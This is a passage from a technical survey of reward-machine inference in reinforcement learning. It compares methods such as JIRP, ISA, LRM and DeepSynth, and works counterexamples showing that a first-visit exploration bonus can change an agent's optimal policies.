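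A wrong prediction is useful evidence only if the rewards are reliable. If the same delivery earns a reward of 0.9 in one trace and 1.1 in another, no deterministic machine fits both. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) handle this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* by using machines whose rewards are random. Parac and colleagues study the separate problem of noisy labels.

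### Rewards for answering a question

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced AFRAI-RL, in which the agent looks for informative traces, whereas JIRP relies on them turning up. AFRAI-RL adapts L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular sequence is correct, which here means whether these symbols would earn these rewards. In an equivalence query, it asks whether the whole automaton is correct and, if not, for a counterexample. A reinforcement learning agent has no teacher, so it has to find the answers by acting.

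To answer a membership query, the agent must produce the queried sequence of symbols. AFRAI-RL builds a temporary automaton that gives a reward of 1 each time the next symbol in the sequence occurs. For "{coffee}, {office}", the agent gets 1 at the coffee machine and then another 1 at the office. These intrinsic rewards come directly from the alphabet. The agent uses them to update one Q-table and learns the task in another from the environment's rewards, so they don't distort the final policy. If the agent can't produce the sequence within 500 episodes, AFRAI-RL records a provisional "no" and corrects it if the sequence occurs later.

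Xu and colleagues compared AFRAI-RL with the SAT version of JIRP on five tasks, with ten runs each. The table shows approximately how many training steps each method took to reach an optimal policy.

| Task | AFRAI-RL | JIRP | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 0.2 million | not reached | 1 million |
| Office: b, c, a, b, c, a | 1.8 million | not reached | 2 million |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 4.0 million | 4.5 million | 6 million |
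| Minecraft: hammer (five events) | 190,000 | not reached | 400,000 |
| Minecraft: spear (five events) | 170,000 | not reached | 250,000 |

The advantage is large on the first task and small on the third. The paper describes its worst result as "88.8% faster", but 88.8 percent is the ratio of 4.0 to 4.5, so the actual saving is about 11 percent.

### Learning from how episodes end

ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata), the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, learns an automaton from the outcomes of whole episodes. It sorts traces into those that reached the goal, those that hit a dead end, such as a broken decoration, and those that ran out of time. The automaton must accept the first kind, reject the second, and neither accept nor reject the third. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for an automaton that meets these conditions. If none exists with the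 current number of states, ISA adds a state and repeats the search.

The agent can use the automaton in two ways. It can learn one option per transition, with a reward of 1 for producing the right event. Alternatively, it can use QRM, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an optional shaping reward based on the potential

$$\Phi(u) = |U| - d(u, u_A)$$

Here $d(u,u_A)$ is the number of transitions from $u$ to the accepting state, and $|U|$ is the number of states in the automaton. The distance can be the length of either the shortest path or the longest path that repeats no state.

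The choice matters in the coffee task. On some of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' grids, the coffee machine and the office share a square, so the automaton also has a direct transition from $u_0$ to $u_A$. With the rejecting state, it has four states. By the shortest path, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are both one transition from the end and have a potential of 3. By the longest path, $u_0$ is two transitions away and has a potential of 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the added rewards are:

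| Transition | Shortest path | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet, nothing happens | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agent picks up coffee | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Has coffee, agent reaches the office | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With the shortest path, fetching coffee earns no more than doing nothing.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran each method 20 times. In the office, both kinds of shaping sped up QRM. The longest-path version was faster than the shortest-path one, except on the task of visiting A, B, C and D, where there is only one path, so the two are identical. With shaping, the agent also found counterexamples earlier, so the automaton changed less often late in training. On a larger Minecraft grid, the shaped agents improved more slowly at first but later overtook the others. In the water world, shaping made almost no difference, as in Camacho and colleagues' experiments with known automata.

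These potentials are not zero when an episode ends. The accepting state has a potential of 4. The distance from the rejecting state is infinite, which the implementation represents as a large number such as a million, so breaking a decoration brings a penalty of about 990,000. Moves on these office grids always succeed, so a good policy can avoid the penalty. On a slippery grid, even a tiny risk of breaking a decoration could make never delivering the coffee the best policy. Grześ's correction would prevent this.

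The search for an automaton takes longer as tasks grow. ILASP needed an average of 0.4 seconds for the coffee task and 163 seconds for visiting A, B, C and D. For the hardest Minecraft task, with five subgoals and eight automaton states, it exceeded a two-hour limit in 9 of the 20 runs.

### Predicting observations instead of rewards

A reward machine can predict every reward correctly and still be of no use to the agent. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of a 2019 paper, gives the example of three rooms joined by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green room or the blue one, and eating it gives a reward of 1. The agent sees only the room it is in. A one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for "ate a cookie" predicts the rewards perfectly but doesn't help the agent remember where the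 cookie is.

Their method, LRM, therefore looks for a machine that helps predict the next symbol. For each machine state $u$ and current symbol $\sigma$, let $N_{u,\sigma}$ be the set of symbols that have come next in the traces. LRM minimizes the sum of $\log |N_{u,\sigma}|$ over every step, with a limit on the number of states. Without memory, five symbols can follow the hallway: the orange room, and the green and blue rooms with or without a cookie. Each step from the hallway then adds $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ to the sum. In a state that records that the cookie is in the green room, only three symbols can follow, so the step adds $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

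The agent first acts at random to collect traces. A local search then starts from a random machine, tries every change to a single transition, keeps the best one, and restarts when no change helps. The agent then trains on the environment's own reward. If it uses QRM, the machine's rewards are averages of those in the traces. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the local search with exact solvers under a ten-minute limit. The exact solvers did better on 1,000 steps of experience, but local search found the best machines in every test with a million steps.

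Counterfactual updates need more care here than on the coffee grid. An agent that walks into the green room and sees a cookie shouldn't use this experience to update the state "the cookie is in the blue room", where it could not have happened. LRM skips an update when the observation is impossible in that state according to the machine, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

LRM outperformed several standard deep learning methods in three environments of this kind. Its objective is less suitable for the coffee task. Unless a proposition marks the reward itself, carrying coffee doesn't change what the agent will see next, so tracking the coffee doesn't improve the objective. This may be why LRM did not reach an optimal policy on any of the five tasks in the AFRAI-RL experiments.

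### Before the first reward

Inferring the automaton from rewards is circular, because the automaton is meant to help the agent find the reward, but inferring it requires rewarded traces. If no trace in the hand-worked example had received a reward, all the nodes would merge into a single state that always outputs 0. A potential computed from this machine is constant, so it favours no action. The machine also predicts every unrewarded trace correctly, so JIRP has no counterexample to learn from until the agent finds a reward by chance.

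AFRAI-RL likewise relies on a randomly acting agent for its first counterexamples. ISA doesn't run ILASP until the agent has reached the goal once. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues chose this rule because, in tasks with many dead ends, starting earlier kept producing counterexamples that only refined the paths to failure.

So inference from rewards doesn't help with the first success. The random agent in the earlier calculation completed a six-event task once in a million attempts, and would therefore still need about a million attempts before any of these methods could infer the sequence. After that, progress can be fast. ISA learned the automaton for visiting A, B, C and D from an average of only 1.6 successful traces, 15 dead ends and 38 incomplete traces.

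One way around the problem is to include easier versions of the task. In the office environment, ISA trained on 50 random grids at once, so an automaton learned from a grid where the goal was close could guide the agent on the others. Another way is to learn from something other than reward. LRM and DeepSynth can build a machine from unrewarded traces, though random exploration still has to produce the relevant events. An agent can also learn from someone who already knows the task.

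### When a new automaton replaces the old one

Each new automaton changes the meaning of the agent's Q-table. Suppose the agent has trained on the one-state machine that rewards any visit to the office, and inference then produces the correct machine for the coffee task. Both machines have a state called $u_0$, so if the agent keeps its old values for $u_0$, it will keep heading to the office without coffee.

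The old values are still useful for a different state. In the old $u_0$, the office earns 1 and the coffee machine earns 0, which is how $u_1$ works in the new machine. JIRP detects this by checking whether two states would give the same rewards for every sequence of symbols. If so, it copies the values. The agent can then already get from the coffee machine to the office and only has to learn how to fetch the coffee.

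The other methods keep less:

| Method | Evidence for the automaton | What the agent keeps after a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| JIRP | Rewards that differ from the prediction | Values of equivalent states |
| ISA with QRM | Outcomes of episodes | Nothing |
| ISA with options | Outcomes of episodes | The options, but not the policy that chooses between them |
| LRM | Symbols that the machine did not predict | Nothing |

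ISA can keep its options because "get coffee" is the same skill in any automaton. For a new event formula, it copies the option whose formula shares the most required events with the new one. In one run of the coffee task, ISA learned an automaton around episode 300. The agent with options recovered quickly, while the QRM agent needed some more episodes to catch up. In the water world, forgetting mattered less, probably because the agent could relearn from stored experience.

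Shaping adds a further complication, because a shaped Q-table holds each true value minus the potential of its state. If JIRP's copying rule moved values from a state with a potential of 1 to one with a potential of 2, every copied entry would be 1 too high. The ranking of actions within that state would be unaffected, but Q-learning updates would spread the error to other states. Subtracting 1 from each copied entry would fix it. An agent that resets its table doesn't have this problem, and by Wiewiora's equivalence the new potential then acts as initial Q-values.

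Changing the automaton between two steps would also break Devlin and Kudenko's rule that each step must subtract the potential the previous step added. ISA and LRM avoid this by ending the episode when they adopt a new automaton partway through it, and JIRP changes the automaton between episodes.

### Recovering the automaton from an expert

Two studies from 2026 remove the need for a hand-made labelling function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replace symbols with conditions on the raw observations, and one of their two algorithms also learns the machine. They report the same results as existing reward machine methods.

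Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay assume even less about the task in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (April 2026). Their method uses no rewards, labels or automaton states. It takes as input the environment's transition probabilities, an upper limit on the number of automaton states, and how an expert acts after any sequence of environment states. If the expert goes left on a square after one history and down on the same square after another, the two histories must lead to different automaton states. A SAT solver looks for a labelling function and a set of transitions that satisfy all such constraints.

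Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps contain all the available information, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the maximum number of automaton states. For 16 squares and four automaton states, this is 256 steps, but nine were enough in their experiments on a 4-by-4 grid. On a task of patrolling four rooms in order, all 36 solutions the method found were the same automaton and room layout with different names.

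Nine steps already produced 414 million constraints, taking up about 25 GB. The active version of the method queries the expert's behaviour only where the answer would be most informative. It starts from shorter histories, which leave many candidate automata, and chooses pairs of histories that lead to the same state in about half the candidates and to different states in the rest.

| Patrol task | All histories | Active version |
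|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Constraints | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for constraints | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The active version started with 1,152 candidates and narrowed them down to the correct solutions by step 13 in 96.6 percent of 30 trials. With randomly chosen questions, an average of 378 candidates remained. In a second task, picking up and dropping off goods, the active version succeeded by step 12 in all 15 trials, while random questions had not helped even by step 20.

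This method avoids the problem of the first reward only because the expert has already solved the task. It also needs the expert's exact action probabilities, which in practice somebody would have to estimate from demonstrations.

### Whether sparse reward can teach the state

An agent with a recurrent neural network has its own memory, so it might learn the automaton state without explicit inference. Allchin tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (July 2026). In each episode, a hidden automaton reads a sequence of symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton state. It gets a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state, and nothing before then.

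Allchin measured the agent's success as a share of the best achievable rate. He also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the true automaton state from the network's internal activity. The network could represent these states perfectly when he trained it directly to predict them, so any failure came from learning by reward.

One task was parity, where the agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even. With A2C, a fairly weak training method, the agent scored 0.66, about the same as random play (0.67), and the probe did no better than chance. With PPO, a stronger method, the agent scored about 0.8 and learned some of the state. In another family of tasks, the symbols spelled a binary number that had to be divisible by $k$. With PPO, the agent scored 0.94 for $k=3$ but only 0.46 for $k=11$.

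Allchin then generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and trained PPO on each five times. He grouped the automata by whether any symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. In a permutation automaton, such as parity, no symbol does this, so the agent has to keep track of the whole sequence.

| Outcome | Permutation automata (103) | Others (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Network did not learn the state | 86 | 20 |
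| Network learned the state but scored below 0.85 | 8 | 13 |
| Solved | 9 | 17 |

Allchin suggests that random symbols hide the effect of early choices. On parity, a single later random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so an early choice has no visible effect on the final reward. The coffee automaton is in the easier group because it is not a permutation automaton, since {coffee} leads to $u_1$ from both $u_0$ and $u_1$. However, PPO solved only about a third of that group. The 13 in the middle row also show that knowing the automaton state is not enough to act well.

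The results depend on the training method and the amount of training. With five times as much training, A2C rose from 0.51 to 0.95 on divisibility by 3 but stayed at the random level on parity.

Potential-based shaping helped the network learn the state. Allchin used the best achievable chance of success from each automaton state as the potential. The probe's accuracy on parity was then 30 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common state, compared with 13 to 20 for PPO on the sparse reward. A network also trained to predict the true state reached 28. The potential depends on a hidden state, but the symbols the agent has seen determine that state, so a policy with enough memory can still meet the theorem's first condition. However, Allchin computed the potential from the known automaton, which an agent with only a sparse reward doesn't have.

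## Rewarding each new symbol, 2019 to 2024

DeepSynth, which Hasanbeig and colleagues released in 2019 and presented at AAAI in 2021, infers its automaton from the agent's traces. Even before the agent earns any extrinsic reward, these traces show which events it can bring about and in what order. DeepSynth also gives the agent an intrinsic reward for each symbol it has not yet seen in the current episode. The agent can therefore start learning before its first extrinsic reward, whereas JIRP and ISA have to wait for one.

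DeepSynth works in a loop:

1. The agent explores, and the labelling function turns every state it reaches into a symbol.
2. A SAT solver looks for the smallest automaton that fits the recorded traces.
3. The agent trains a separate neural network for each automaton state, using the task's reward plus the bonus for new symbols.

When the agent comes across a symbol that is not in the automaton's alphabet, the solver extends the automaton and training continues.

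### The first-visit bonus

After each step, the agent receives the total reward

$$r^T = \hat{r} + \mu\, r^i, \qquad r^i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } L(s') \notin \Sigma_{\text{seen}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the extrinsic reward, $\eta$ is a fixed positive number and $\mu$ is the weight of the bonus. $L(s')$ is the symbol for the state the agent has reached, and $\Sigma_{\text{seen}}$ is the set of symbols it has already seen in the current episode. The bonus is the "first time only" rule that Bacchus and colleagues wrote in PLTL, applied to every symbol.

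The rule prevents the endless loop in the coffee task. With $\mu\eta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and ignoring the empty symbol, an agent that steps on and off the coffee machine's square forever now earns 0.2 in total instead of 1.05. An agent that delivers the coffee earns 0.2 at the machine and 1.2 at the office, for a discounted total of about 1.07. Hasanbeig and colleagues also state a theorem that the bonus never changes which policies are optimal, but checking that claim takes more than one example.

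The agent can earn the full bonus again in every episode. If it could earn the bonus only once in all of training, it would have no reason to return to an early event until it had found something beyond that event.

This bonus depends only on symbols, so an agent could earn it without an automaton. The automaton lets the agent remember which stage it has reached. The journal version, *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2024), makes the bonus depend on the automaton by rewarding each new automaton state instead of each new symbol.

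### Inferring the automaton

The solver has examples of sequences that occurred but none of impossible ones, so a single state with a loop for every symbol would fit any set of traces without recording anything about order. A window length $w$ (3 in the experiments) and a compliance length $l$ (2) help DeepSynth find a small automaton that does reflect the order of events.

Take a player in Montezuma's Revenge who goes back and forth between a ladder and a rope before reaching a second ladder. Without the empty symbols, the trace might be: middle ladder, rope, middle ladder, rope, middle ladder, rope, right ladder. The algorithm processes it as follows:

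1. It slides a window of three symbols along the trace. This gives five segments, but only three different ones, and the solver has to fit only those three.
2. It asks the solver for an automaton with one state. The solver returns the state with three loops.
3. It checks every pair of consecutive symbols that this automaton allows. There are nine, and only three occur in the trace: middle ladder then rope, rope then middle ladder, and rope then right ladder. It forbids the other six and searches again.
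4. No automaton with two states meets these conditions, so it tries three states and succeeds.
5. It checks that the new automaton accepts the whole trace. If not, it would add the shortest rejected beginning of the trace to the solver's input and repeat the search.

The resulting automaton has three transitions:

| From | Symbol | To |
|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ (start) | middle ladder | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | rope | $q_1$ |
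| $q_1$ | right ladder | $q_3$ |

The automaton accepts the trace and also the direct route of middle ladder, rope and right ladder, which the player has not yet taken. But it also accepts "right ladder" as a first move, which may be impossible in the game. A higher $l$ makes the automaton follow the observed sequences more exactly, but the search takes longer.

In experiments, the algorithm's running time grew linearly with trace length when it used windows and exponentially when it did not. Hasanbeig and colleagues tried several window lengths and got the same automaton each time.

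### One network for each automaton state

On the coffee grid, a table with one row per product state was enough. A game screen needs a neural network, and DeepSynth trains one for each automaton state. The network $B_q$ estimates the Q-values while the automaton is in state $q$. If an action moves the automaton from $q$ to $q'$, the agent adjusts $B_q(s,a)$ towards

$$r^T + \gamma \max_{a'} B_{q'}(s',a')$$

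The second term comes from the next state's network, so value can pass from one network to another. Once the agent has opened a door, the network for the stage after the key learns a high value for reaching a door. The network for the stage before the key then learns a high value for getting the key, and so on back to the start.

Each network has its own store of recent experience, so in Montezuma's Revenge the many frames from the start of the game cannot displace the few from near the key. Each store holds 15,000 frames in that game. The exploration rate $\varepsilon$ also falls at a different speed in each automaton state, so an agent that has just reached a new stage still tries many random actions there.

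Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried a single network that received the automaton state as an extra input, either as an integer or as a one-hot code (a list of zeros with a single 1). It performed poorly. They suspect the network treated the states as if they had a numerical order. This is plausible for integers but less so for one-hot codes, which are all equally far apart.

Because each state has its own network, a large automaton means many networks to train. On one test task, a standard state-merging tool produced an automaton with 49 states, while DeepSynth produced one with six. DeepSynth also avoids the retraining that LRM requires every time the automaton changes. New traces only add behaviour to the existing automaton, so the agent keeps all its networks and creates one more for each new state.

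### From the ladder to the door

The agent in Montezuma's Revenge sees the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The game gives 100 points for taking the key in the first room and another 300 for opening one of the room's two doors. The table traces an episode in which the agent does both.

| Object touched for the first time | Automaton state afterwards | Points from the game | Bonus |
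|---|---|---|---|
| Middle ladder | $q_2$ | 0 | $\mu\eta$ |
| Rope | $q_3$ | 0 | $\mu\eta$ |
| Right ladder | $q_4$ | 0 | $\mu\eta$ |
| Left ladder | $q_5$ | 0 | $\mu\eta$ |
| Key | $q_6$ | 100 | $\mu\eta$ |
| Door | $q_7$ | 300 | $\mu\eta$ |

Before discounting, the agent collects 400 points and six bonuses. It gets nothing more for touching a ladder or the rope again on its way to the door. If it loses a life, a new episode begins and all six bonuses are available again.

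The agent starts training without this automaton. It first explores at random with a single network until it has collected a preset number of samples, and the solver builds an initial automaton from them. Random exploration often reaches the right ladder but rarely the key. The bonuses make the agent return reliably to the furthest objects it knows, from which it is more likely to find the next one. Each discovery then adds to the automaton.

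The agent also found that it can jump straight onto the rope without climbing down the middle ladder, so the final automaton has a direct transition from $q_1$ to $q_3$. An agent that takes this shortcut gets one fewer bonus but reaches the key sooner.

### What the designers supplied

Hasanbeig and colleagues describe DeepSynth as "fully-unsupervised". The agent starts without knowing what the task is or how the objects relate to each other, but its labelling function works only if existing image segmentation software can pick out the objects on the screen.

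The software also has to tell the three ladders apart. If all three had the same label, the agent would earn a bonus only for the middle ladder, even though it has to use the other two to reach the key.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also edited the alphabet by hand. They left out the player's own figure, which would otherwise be part of every symbol, and the skull that guards the key. Touching the skull kills the player, and they explain that a symbol that ends the game doesn't help exploration. With the skull in the alphabet, the agent would earn a bonus once per life for running into it. This might not have ruined the training, since an agent that dies early also misses all the later bonuses, but they report no experiment with the skull included.

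Leaving it out required a little knowledge of the game. A program could probably have left it out automatically, because the emulator already signals to DeepSynth when the player loses a life.

### What the bonus and the automaton each contribute

To test the bonus, Hasanbeig and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0 and kept the rest of the method. The agent never got the key or opened a door in Montezuma's Revenge. The published curves, which average five runs in the journal version, show no reward within 300,000 steps, but the agent might have found some with more training. LRM, which also infers an automaton but has no bonus, scored nothing either.

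This is expected from the method's design, because the automaton can record that the agent has reached the right ladder but gives the agent no incentive to go there.

Neither version of the paper tests an agent with the bonus but no automaton, so the Montezuma's Revenge experiment shows that the bonus was necessary but not how much the automaton added. Hasanbeig and colleagues propose a related future experiment that would give DQN the segmented objects and their positions as extra input.

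The other 22 experiments, mostly on grids, are more informative about the automaton. In these, the agent earned a reward only for completing the whole task. The table gives the number of episodes to convergence for some of them, averaged over ten runs. The first four use a 100-square grid modelled on Minecraft.

| Events required, in order | DeepSynth | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Wood, craft table | 25 | 40 |
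| Iron, wood, smith table | 40 | timed out |
| Wood, grass, iron, craft table | 40 | timed out |
| Wood, iron, craft table, gold | 70 | timed out |
| One region, noisy grid of 120 squares | 10 | 10 |
| One region, noisy grid of 400 squares | 20 | 20 |
| Four regions, noisy grid of 400 squares | 100 | timed out |
| One region, slippery grid with unsafe squares | 150 | 150 |
| Four regions, slippery grid with unsafe squares | 400 | timed out |

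DQN timed out on ten of the 22 tasks, and those ten all required at least two events in order. DeepSynth had no advantage on six tasks, five of which had a single goal. It was somewhat faster on the remaining six.

This pattern fits the claim that DeepSynth helps with sequences, but the comparison with DQN is uneven. On the Minecraft grid, the agent's state is its square, so DQN has no record of what the agent has collected. It can fail however well it explores, like an agent without an automaton on the coffee grid. A fairer baseline would be DQN with a record of past events.

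On the task with wood, grass, iron and a craft table, Hasanbeig and colleagues trained DeepSynth and a baseline without an automaton on the same 6,000 samples. DeepSynth converged, but the baseline failed even with 60,000 samples. Because both methods learned from the same experience, better exploration cannot explain the difference. The grid tasks are therefore mainly evidence that the automaton helps by serving as memory. The evidence that the bonus guides exploration comes from Montezuma's Revenge.

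### Was training a hundred times shorter?

Hasanbeig and colleagues report that DeepSynth needed two orders of magnitude fewer iterations than other methods that solve Montezuma's Revenge, where "solve" means opening a door in the first room. They compare it with three methods that managed this:

- h-DQN, from *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which one network chooses an object such as the key as a goal and another learns to reach it;
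- FeUdal, from *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which a manager network sets goals for a worker network;
- LSTM, a single recurrent network that served as the baseline for FeUdal.

DeepSynth converged after 300,000 steps. By the figures that Hasanbeig and colleagues give for the others, the savings are:

| Method | Steps before it opened a door | Ratio to DeepSynth |
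|---|---|---|
| h-DQN | 2 million | about 7 |
| FeUdal | 100 million | about 330 |
| LSTM | 200 million | about 670 |

The saving is well over a hundredfold against FeUdal and the LSTM but only about sevenfold against h-DQN. The sevenfold figure is more informative because h-DQN, like DeepSynth, used objects, while FeUdal and the LSTM had to learn from the screen alone. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) points out that h-DQN must rely on some form of object detection. Much of the larger saving may therefore come from knowing what the objects are.

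The comparison also depends on the unit. The results table in the journal version lists 300,000 for Montezuma's Revenge under "episodes to convergence". If these were episodes, DeepSynth would lose its advantage over h-DQN once episodes averaged more than about seven steps, and over FeUdal once they averaged more than about 330.

But the number is almost certainly a count of steps, because the training curves are plotted against steps and end at 300,000, and the exploration rate reaches its final value after 150,000 frames. The column heading is correct for the grid tasks, but the Montezuma's Revenge row seems to have been added without changing the unit.

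Hasanbeig and colleagues don't say whether the 300,000 steps include the initial phase of random exploration. Their figures are also hard to check against the FeUdal paper, which measures training in epochs. It reports that FeUdal solved the first room in under 200 epochs and that the LSTM needed more than 300, which agrees with the order in the table but suggests a smaller gap.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft today

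To pass the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms and collect three of its four keys (*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, 2026). The player also has to save two of those keys until the third-to-last room. A bonus for each new symbol could discourage the agent from saving keys, because it rewards the agent for opening the first door it reaches, even if the agent should keep the key.

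Earlier agents went further than DeepSynth. FeUdal explored several rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* reports that Ape-X DQfD, an agent trained partly on expert play, beat the first level.

Researchers still use the game to test exploration, and they still give their agents different amounts of help. *TopoExplore* (2026) reads the current level, room, keys and position directly from the game's memory. This avoids object detection, but it works only because the researchers control the emulator.

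*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug that makes even the extrinsic reward unreliable. In one room of each level, a player carrying a key can jump from a rope onto a skull's platform, lose the key and gain points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can repeat this forever without progressing. The paper's method explores with many copies of the agent at once, and it needed an added check to replace any copy caught in this loop. A first-visit bonus does not prevent such loops, because the points come from the game itself.

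Tests based on Minecraft have changed even more. DeepSynth's version has four moves and six kinds of object. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four language-model agents finished the real game in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. Their only instruction was to defeat the dragon at the end, and they planned the intermediate steps themselves.

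### Symbols compared with novelty in general

DeepSynth's bonus is one of many rewards for novelty, and most of the others need no alphabet. Count-based bonuses reward observations the agent has rarely made. A common form is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th appearance of an observation, so the bonus falls from 1 at the first appearance to 0.1 at the hundredth. Prediction-based rewards are higher for observations the agent did not expect.

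Rewards like these can attract an agent to meaningless randomness. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, demonstrate this with a machine that has an alarm and a display. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes:

- inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off;
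- play, which doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on, showing random colours and digits that the agent can influence.

The agent already knows the rule that produces the colours and digits, so it has nothing to learn from the display. It can hear the alarm in both modes. Inspection is therefore the better way to explore. An agent that inspects could simulate everything the display would have shown, whereas one that plays can never rule out that a silent alarm will sound later.

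Viteri and colleagues worked out which mode an agent would choose if it maximized each kind of reward exactly:

| What the agent gets a reward for | Its choice |
|---|---|
| Rare observations, over at least 64 steps | Play |
| Unexpected observations, with any discount factor below 1 | Play |
| Influence over what it will observe | Play |
| Information gained about the alarm, with any discount factor below 1 | Inspection |

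The result for unexpected observations can be explained in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. Both modes start with one of four equally likely observations, worth two bits. After that, the random colour adds one bit on every second step in play mode, while the blank display in inspection mode adds none. The agent can't predict the colours even if it knows they are random, so the reward in play mode never runs out.

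These results concern ideal policies in an environment built to expose the problem. An agent in training might never find the ideal policy, and it might learn about the alarm along the way. But the results show that the rewards are at fault, because a better learning algorithm would only bring the agent closer to the ideal policy.

A first-visit bonus limits the reward an agent can collect from a random display, because the display can produce only so many different symbols, but the display can still attract the agent. If the four possible observations in the alarm example were the symbols, a playing agent would eventually see all four, while an inspecting agent would see 2.25 on average, so in a long episode without discounting the agent would still choose to play.

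The choice of alphabet makes the larger difference. If the only propositions were "the agent has inspected the machine" and "the alarm is ringing", the display would earn the agent no bonus. Likewise, DeepSynth's agent ignores random changes on the screen because they earn a bonus only if they produce a new set of named objects. This protection depends on a person or detector having chosen objects that matter.

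Viteri and colleagues found another weakness that also affects rewards for new symbols. In a second example, an agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. One reward they tested adds up how far the agent's beliefs move at each step. Without discounting, it gives 1.875 for learning all four bits together and 3 for learning three separately, so the agent chooses to learn less. A first-visit bonus similarly favors events made up of many pieces. If the segmentation software split the rope into three objects, climbing it would earn three bonuses, while the key would still earn one.

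## Does the first-visit bonus preserve the task? 2021 to 2026

An agent that earns DeepSynth's bonus for a new symbol never has to pay it back. Even so, the 2021 version of the paper includes a theorem (Theorem 5.1) which states that the bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To prove it, Hasanbeig and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based shaping and apply the policy invariance theorem of 1999. Their potential is

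$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} \mu\eta/\gamma & \text{if } L(s) \notin \Sigma_{\text{seen}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with a new symbol, whose potential is $\mu\eta/\gamma$. The shaping formula, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, adds $\gamma \times \mu\eta/\gamma = \mu\eta$, which equals the bonus. On the next step, the formula should subtract $\mu\eta/\gamma$ because the agent is leaving that state. After discounting, this would cancel the gain.

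But the agent saw the symbol when it arrived, so by the time it leaves, the symbol is in $\Sigma_{\text{seen}}$ and the potential of that state has dropped to 0. The formula therefore subtracts nothing, which breaks Devlin and Kudenko's rule for potentials that change during learning.

The proof also cites Grześ, who showed that the potential must be zero wherever the episode stops. The potential here doesn't meet that condition. If the goal has its own symbol, the agent first sees that symbol on the last step, when the potential is $\mu\eta/\gamma$.

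### Two counterexamples

A faulty proof doesn't make a theorem false, but two small tasks show that this one is. The first takes place in a corridor of four squares:

Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. Reaching the gem earns no task reward. The agent gets a bonus of 0.3 the first time it reaches the gem and another 0.3 at the goal. Unlabelled squares earn no bonus. The discount factor is 0.9.

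The direct route reaches the goal with the second action, for a total of $0.9 \times 1.3 = 1.17$. The other route goes left to the gem, then back through the start, and reaches the goal with the fourth action. It earns $0.3 + 0.729 \times 1.3 \approx 1.248$. The agent with the bonus therefore prefers the detour, although it is worth only 0.729 in task reward and the direct route is worth 0.9. (If the empty symbol also earned a bonus, the totals would be 1.47 and 1.52, in the same order.)

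The second task has no discounting, but on the way back from the gem the agent has a 20 percent chance of dying, which ends the episode. The direct route earns 1.30. The route past the gem earns $0.3 + 0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.34$ on average, so the agent goes for the gem and its success rate falls from 100 to 80 percent.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also argue informally that the agent will eventually abandon any bad behaviour the bonus encouraged, because the extrinsic reward is much larger than the bonus. In both counterexamples, however, the task reward is more than three times the bonus, and the agent still takes the wrong route. For this to happen, the bonus only has to outweigh the task reward lost by taking the detour, which is just 0.171 in the corridor.

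The threshold depends on the task and on the discount factor. In the corridor, the detour gives a higher return if the bonus is above about 0.21. With a discount factor of 0.99, which DeepSynth used in Montezuma's Revenge, delay reduces the return less, so a bonus of just over 0.02 is enough. In the version with the risk of death, the threshold is 0.25.

The damage is limited, however. With $n$ symbols and a bonus of $b$ for each, the bonuses in one episode total between 0 and $nb$, so a policy that is best for the combined reward can fall short of the best task return by at most $nb$. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, with six objects and a bonus of one game point each, the most the agent can lose is 6 points out of 400. A flat bonus for every arrival has no such limit, because the agent can collect it forever.

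The limit is less reassuring when the alphabet is large. Suppose an agent has to choose between the goal and a locked room with five different gems, with no discounting. It would earn 1.5 from the gems and 1.3 from the goal, so it chooses the gems and never completes the task.

### Paying the bonus back

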